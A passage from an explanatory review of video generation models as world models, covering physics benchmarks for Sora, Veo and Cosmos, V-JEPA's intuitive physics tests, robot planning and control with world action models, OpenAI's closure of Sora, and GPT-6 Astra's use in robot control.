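Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. The researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that accepts video, pairs of real and generated clips and asked it to pick out the generated one. It succeeded only 55.6% of the time with Sora, barely better than guessing, and at least 74.8% of the time with every other model. Across the eight systems, realism and physical accuracy had no statistically significant correlation (*r* = −0.46), though eight systems are too few to rule out a link. The negative sign comes entirely from Sora,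 and without it the published figures give a weak positive correlation of about 0.2. The results do show that the model with the most realistic videos can also be the least physically accurate.

Part of Sora's low score has little to do with physics. Sora often cut to another shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and a cut registers as motion in nearly every pixel. Motamed and colleagues expected a version that followed this instruction to do substantially better. But people also judged VideoPoet's videos more physically plausible than Sora's, by 19 to 6, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

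In their 2025 preprint, Motamed and colleagues were optimistic that predicting future frames could lead to a much better understanding of physics. They left open whether scaling alone would be enough or whether models would need to interact with the world.

### Results for current models

The 2024 scores are now of historical interest, and Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) have since revised the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, they found unclear prompts or irrelevant movement in more than half of its test videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but omitted the ball's speed, which a still image doesn't show. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and scored every video separately.

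The scores below are for videos generated from one image and a prompt. Most come from a comparison in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), and the October 2025 figure for Sora 2 comes from Rädsch and colleagues.

| Model | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|
| Second real take | 100 |
| Cosmos 3 Super (Nvidia), 64 billion parameters | 42.7 |
| Sora 2, October 2025, single run | 40.6 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 |
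| Cosmos 3 Nano (Nvidia), 16 billion parameters | 37.3 |
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent) | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba), 14 billion parameters | 32.2 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 26.5 |

Sora 2 scored 40.6 with the benchmark's original prompts in October 2025, shortly after its release. With the same prompts, it scored 16.0 in December and 15.7 in April 2026. Rewritten prompts raised the April score to 26.5, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. Repeated runs in April differed by about a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. OpenAI may have changed the model or the way its service handled prompts. In either case, 26.5 is a poor measure of Sora 2's best performance.

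Nvidia's two models give some support to OpenAI's view of scale. The larger has four times as many parameters and scores 5.4 points higher, though the models may differ in more than size. The best models in the table still score less than half as much as a second real take.

Models do much better on tests that ask only whether a video is plausible. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) uses automatically generated questions about the objects, actions and physics in a video. On physics, Sora 2 scored 0.69 out of 1 and Veo 3 scored 0.68, well ahead of the open models in the comparison. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five rules it follows, such as that objects don't float or pass through each other. Cosmos 3 Nano gets 4.5 of the 5 points, yet with ordinary prompts it scores only about 30 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified.

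Current models are good at avoiding obvious violations and much worse at predicting what a particular set of objects will do. LeCun described a similar gap when he said that a generator only has to produce one plausible sample. A video can follow all five rules and still show the dominoes falling past the duck. Physics-IQ can be too strict, however, because it also gives lower scores to videos that show a different but equally possible outcome.

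### Veo 3 as a general problem solver

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 an image and an instruction for tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, such as finding the edges of objects, showing whether something floats, or moving through a maze. They suggested that a video model can work through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model does in words.

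In mazes on a five-by-five grid, Veo 3 found a valid path in at least one of ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. That is fast progress, but a model that solved each maze in only about 14% of single attempts would also reach 78% with ten tries, if the attempts were independent and the mazes equally hard. For many of the other tasks, the researchers counted any success in a dozen attempts as a sign of the ability. That is reasonable for finding out what a model can do at all, but an agent that relies on a prediction has to act before it can find out which of ten videos was right.

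The service also used a language model to rewrite prompts. The researchers found that Gemini alone could not reliably solve some of the main tasks, including the mazes, from the image, so the video model probably contributed to the solutions.

### Detecting impossible events

Developmental psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them a possible event and an impossible one. If a baby looks longer at the impossible event, they infer that the event violated the baby's expectations. Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) adapted this method for V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

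Researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that differ in one respect, which makes one of them physically impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen in both videos but come out again in only one. The researchers measured the distance between V-JEPA's predicted representation of the coming frames and the actual one, and called it "surprise". V-JEPA passed if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

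V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel. Object permanence was among its strengths, and a smaller version scored 86% on IntPhys's tests of it, against 51% for untrained networks. But that smaller version did not do significantly better than untrained networks on GRASP's tests of collisions, solidity or objects keeping their colour, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity or solidity. Even a model trained on 128 hours of video did better than chance on IntPhys, so learning basic physical expectations doesn't seem to require anything like Sora's scale.

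The pixel predictor in the comparison, VideoMAEv2, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than an untrained network. The language models had to say which video was impossible.

The comparison is not a fair test of Sora. Unlike a diffusion model, VideoMAEv2 gives a single guess for the hidden parts of a video, and its training data differed from V-JEPA's. Researchers could test a diffusion model by measuring whether it removes noise less accurately from the impossible video than from the possible one. Garrido and colleagues did not test a large diffusion generator, and they say their results don't rule out that pixel prediction can lead to an understanding of physics.

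The language models in the study are also out of date. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 answered 70% of questions about centres of mass and levers correctly, and the best model reached 85% on Newton's first law, where random guessing would give about 25%. These scores can't be compared directly with V-JEPA's, though, because the questions are about mechanics.

### Using JEPA to improve a generator

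Some researchers have combined the two approaches. WMReward uses V-JEPA 2 to judge the physics of several generated videos and choose the best. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* instead puts JEPA's predictions inside the generator. A JEPA model takes the first frame and predicts representations of seven later moments. The generator keeps these in extra slots and processes them with its video tokens. Training adjusts the slots to match the representation of the real video's future.

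With this addition, Cosmos 3 Nano's score on Physics-IQ Verified rose from 37.3 to 43.6, about the same as the model four times its size. The generator itself grew by less than half a percent. Part of the gain may come from extra training on videos that included physics demonstrations. In a control experiment with a small Wan model, the extra training alone made little difference, but the full method added only 1.5 points to that model's score.

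A separate experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Adding slots without JEPA's forecast lowered the score by 2.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Slots that contained the forecast raised it by 3.7 points, and also training them to match the real future increased the gain to 9.9. All these models were trained on one camera's view of the 66 experiments and tested on the other two views, so the differences between their scores are more informative than the scores alone.

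The results support LeCun's claim that predicted representations contain useful information about how a scene will develop. They give less support to his advice to abandon generative models, because here the representations improved one.

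## Video models in robotics, and OpenAI's change of course

LeCun claimed that modelling the world *for action* by generating pixels is doomed to fail, so robotics is a more direct test of his claim than videos of falling dominoes. Robotics researchers use video models to plan movements, to simulate a robot's surroundings and to control the robot itself.

### Planning: V-JEPA 2 against Cosmos

Meta's researchers compared LeCun's approach with a video generator in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They planned the movements of a robot arm with two models: V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned JEPA, and an early version of Nvidia's video generator Cosmos. The planner received each task as a picture of the desired result, such as the gripper holding a cup. With either model, it chose an action in the same way:

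1. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into representations.
2. The planner draws a batch of random candidate actions, each a small change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.
3. For each candidate, the model predicts the representation of the scene after the action.
4. The planner keeps the candidates whose predictions are closest to the goal and draws the next batch around them. It repeats this ten times.
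5. The arm carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

Step 4 searches for the action *a* that minimises

*E*(*a*) = ‖*P*(*a*, *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal‖₁,

where *z* is the representation of the current image, *s* is the state of the gripper, *P* is the model's prediction, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The success rates below come from ten trials each.

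| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per batch | 80 | 800 |
| Time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Picking up and placing an object took up to 18 actions, which means 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA.

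The comparison is only partly matched. Both planners used the same search method and type of graphics card, and Meta's researchers trained both models on the same robot recordings. But the V-JEPA planner tried ten times as many candidates, which may account for some of its success. Cosmos was also the larger model, with 7 billion parameters to V-JEPA 2-AC's about 1.3 billion, and its earlier training used 20 million hours of video rather than roughly a million. Meta's researchers adapted Cosmos themselves, in what they believed was its first reported use to control a robot, and Nvidia's engineers might have got better results.

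The difference in speed is harder to dismiss. V-JEPA was about 150 times faster, taking 0.002 seconds per candidate compared with about 0.3 for Cosmos. Cosmos had only about five times as many parameters, but as a diffusion model it also had to remove noise over many steps for every prediction. In the 16 seconds V-JEPA took to choose an action, Cosmos could have tried about 53 candidates.

Both planners, though, measured the distance to the goal in their model's own latent space, not in pixels. Only Cosmos's latent space has to hold enough detail for a decoder to rebuild the picture, so a change in lighting may count for as much there as a change in the cup's position. That might be why the Cosmos planner could usually reach a position but hardly ever grasp anything.

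V-JEPA also needed a lot of help from the researchers. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

### Simulation: testing robots inside Veo

Developers need to test a robot's *policy*, the program that chooses its movements from camera images and instructions. Tests on real robots are slow and sometimes dangerous, and a conventional physics simulator needs a model of every object in the scene. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tried a video model instead, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025).

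The team started with Veo 2, a latent diffusion model like Sora, and trained it further on robot recordings. The new version takes an image of the scene and a sequence of arm positions, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, Veo generates the result, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot has completed the task. Unlike Sora, this simulator takes actions as input, and it is close to the practice environment OpenAI described when it released Sora 2.

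The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The main comparison covered eight versions of a Google policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were consistently too low.

The team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They edited images to add toys, change the background or introduce an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then rebuilt those scenes on a real table. The simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would hurt the best policy's performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

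A second measure is based only on the ranking. For each condition, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that condition and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across conditions. The result was 0.06, so the simulator mostly confused conditions whose real success rates were within a few percentage points of each other. Both figures are rough because they come from a handful of conditions.

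The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The gripper touched the hand. When the team rebuilt the scene with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. A simulator can be useful for finding such behaviour even if the success rates it predicts are wrong.

Some of its faults resemble Sora's. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The team says that contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate and that the model cannot yet generate consistent episodes of a minute or more. So a developer could use this simulator to choose between two policies, but not to find out whether a robot will fail once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand.

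### Control: from predicted video to movement

In *V-JEPA 2*, the Cosmos planner was slow partly because it predicted the results of hundreds of candidate actions. Nvidia's DreamZero avoids this search by predicting one future and the movements that go with it. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built it from a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan, the open video generator. They call it a *world action model*, meaning a model that predicts both future observations and the robot's actions. Its prediction can be written as a product:

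*p*(video, actions | past) = *p*(video | past) × *p*(actions | past, video).

Here "past" covers the earlier camera images, the robot's state and the instruction. The first factor is ordinary video prediction, which Wan had already learned from a huge amount of footage. The second is the probability of the movements that would produce the predicted video. DreamZero's network computes both together.

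Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds of movement. After the robot moves, the system replaces the generated frames in the model's memory with real camera images, so errors in the video don't build up from one prediction to the next. A simple implementation took 5.7 seconds per prediction. Nvidia's researchers cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven predictions a second, with faster hardware, better software and fewer denoising steps.

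The researchers compared DreamZero with *vision-language-action models*, which are built by training a language model that accepts images to output robot movements. All the models in the main comparison trained on the same set of about 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot. The tests used places and objects absent from those recordings. On familiar kinds of task, DreamZero averaged 62.2% progress, against 27.4% for the best rival. On ten new kinds, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, against 16.3%.

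"Progress" includes credit for partly completed tasks, so these figures are higher than the robot's success rate. In a separate test with a single arm, DreamZero made 49% progress on new tasks but completed only 22.5% of its attempts. Its two rivals completed 12.5% and 7.5%. The company ran these tests itself, and the success rates are too low for anyone to rely on the robot. Still, the results count against LeCun's forecast that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is doomed.

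Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to errors in the generated video, which the robot then carried out. The physics errors described in the previous section therefore matter a great deal for this kind of control. Better video models should also produce better robots, and the researchers found that a larger video model improved both predictions and actions, which gives some support to OpenAI's view of scale. Runway, which also develops video generators, released a similar model, Praxis-1, with open weights in September 2026.

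### Does the robot have to generate the video?

DreamZero benefits from Wan's training on video and also generates new video every time it acts. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of these two things separately. It compared several versions of one robot model, all built from the same pretrained video generator, on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks. Two versions that generated future frames succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3% of trials. A version that was trained to predict video during robot training but generated none when it acted succeeded in 91.8%, and it ran more than four times as fast as existing systems that generate video first. Removing video prediction from the robot training lowered success to 83.8%.

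On this evidence the generated video adds nothing, but Yuan and colleagues tested their models on tasks the models had been trained for. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) found a different result under other conditions in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*. They compared two matched models on a simulated benchmark called LIBERO and on a variant with altered scenes. Both models had been trained on video prediction, but only one generated future frames when it acted.

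| Success rate | With future frames | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Altered scenes, cameras or instructions | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, known only from video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The researchers then asked how much of the future the model has to generate. Their model normally removed the noise from future frames in ten passes through the video network. They stopped after the first pass, when the frames were still pure noise, and gave the network's internal activations to the part of the model that chooses actions. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this version beat the one without future frames by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

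So the model seems to need some computation about the future, but not a finished picture. Zhou, Ni and colleagues built a model that makes only this one pass. It succeeded in 79.5% of trials with altered scenes and ran 3.8 times as fast as the model that generated the full video. *iWAM* (2026) describes another method that takes actions from a single pass of a video model.

These experiments support LeCun's claim that generating visual details is wasteful, because the robot gains almost nothing from them. But they don't support his advice to abandon generative models, because the activations that help the robot come from networks trained to generate video.

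### Why OpenAI closed Sora

While robotics researchers were finding uses for video models, OpenAI was short of computing power. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would close the Sora app, website and developer API. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora used a lot of computation while OpenAI wanted to focus on fewer products. A spokesperson told Axios that the research team would continue its "world simulation research to advance robotics". Peebles announced on 17 April that he was leaving OpenAI, and OpenAI ended the product on 26 April.

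Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained the decision that month in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He called the Sora models "incredible" but said they were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series. OpenAI builds the two in very different ways, so it has to fund separate research on each. It kept image generation in ChatGPT because that feature runs on the GPT architecture. Brockman said OpenAI didn't have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

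He also said there had been a debate about how far text models could go and whether they could really grasp how the world works, and that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI". He gave the example of a physicist who had been working on a problem for some time, gave it to a GPT model and had a solution 12 hours later.

This is a clear change from 2024, when OpenAI called simulating the world an important milestone on the way to AGI. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since simulation could be a milestone on one route to AGI and unnecessary on another. But if Brockman is right, OpenAI can reach AGI without first building a good video simulator, and it loses its main reason to give Sora computing power.

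The closure isn't evidence that video models failed to learn physics. Brockman cited no test that Sora had failed. He presented the decision as a matter of "sequencing and timing" and said he was not ranking the importance of the two kinds of research. A company with limited computing power can drop a promising project because another looks more promising or will produce results sooner. His confidence in text models isn't independent evidence against Sora, because he was defending a bet OpenAI had already made. Solving a physicist's problem also doesn't show that a model can predict where a cup will land. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on GPT.

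OpenAI has since given the research a larger role in its plans for robots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* that the company's robotics team grew out of a world simulation programme, led by Aditya Ramesh, that had absorbed the Sora team. OpenAI was hiring engineers for hardware, operations and machine learning. It wants its first robots to help build infrastructure, and hopes everyone will eventually have a personal robot. OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics division in 2020 because it believed it could reach AGI faster without robots.

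### GPT-6 Astra and the robot arm

The GPT branch then turned out to be useful for robots too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The benchmark tables on its launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, cover areas such as coding, science and computer use but include no test of robot control. Within about a week, an OpenAI employee had connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt the results were "astonishingly good", according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

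Astra can control an arm without a separate robot model. It receives camera images and the arm's current position, and outputs how far the gripper should move and turn, as numbers. Ordinary control software carries out the movement and sends back new images. Astra doesn't generate a video of the outcome before choosing a movement.

The robotics company Galbot compared this method with specialised models in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten simulated tasks, mostly picking up objects and putting them in the right place, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. DreamZero succeeded in 17, and a policy built on Nvidia's newer Cosmos 3 in 18. None of the specialised models had trained on the test tasks. This is the best evidence so far for Brockman's bet, because a general model from the GPT series beat two robot models built on video pretraining.

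That result holds only for fairly simple movements. On ten harder two-armed tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 26% of trials. With simulated robot hands it scored 16.6 out of 100, while a specialised vision-language-action model scored 44.2. It also failed all five attempts to guide a walking robot through an obstacle course. One 30-second run required 250 calls to Astra, which averaged about 40 seconds each and took nearly three hours in total. The run was possible only because the simulator paused the physics while Astra was computing.

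In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 further trials and found a similar pattern. Astra succeeded in 76.0% of trials on RoboTwin, compared with 91.8% for Yuan and colleagues' video-trained model. The comparison is loose, because that model had trained on 27,500 demonstrations of the tasks, while Astra only had examples in its prompt. On real robots and without examples, Astra succeeded in 40% of trials. It did worst, at 11.1%, on a new set of simulated tasks that require exact alignment, combined turning and sliding, and anticipating what a movement will do.

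LeCun would expect Astra to be poor at predicting the results of a movement. But Zhou, Hou and colleagues' tasks also require precise movement, so the low score doesn't show which ability Astra lacks. A November pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) describes Astra as a capable planner that is weak at physical execution, where robot-specific policies still do better. Williams points out that Astra is also too large to run on board a robot.

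For now, the two kinds of model may work better together. When Galbot used Astra to review and correct the movements that a specialised model proposed, the success rate on the harder two-armed tasks rose from 26% to 48%. The specialised model supplied about 86% of the movements. It was a vision-language-action model, so the result doesn't show whether a video-based policy would work better with Astra.
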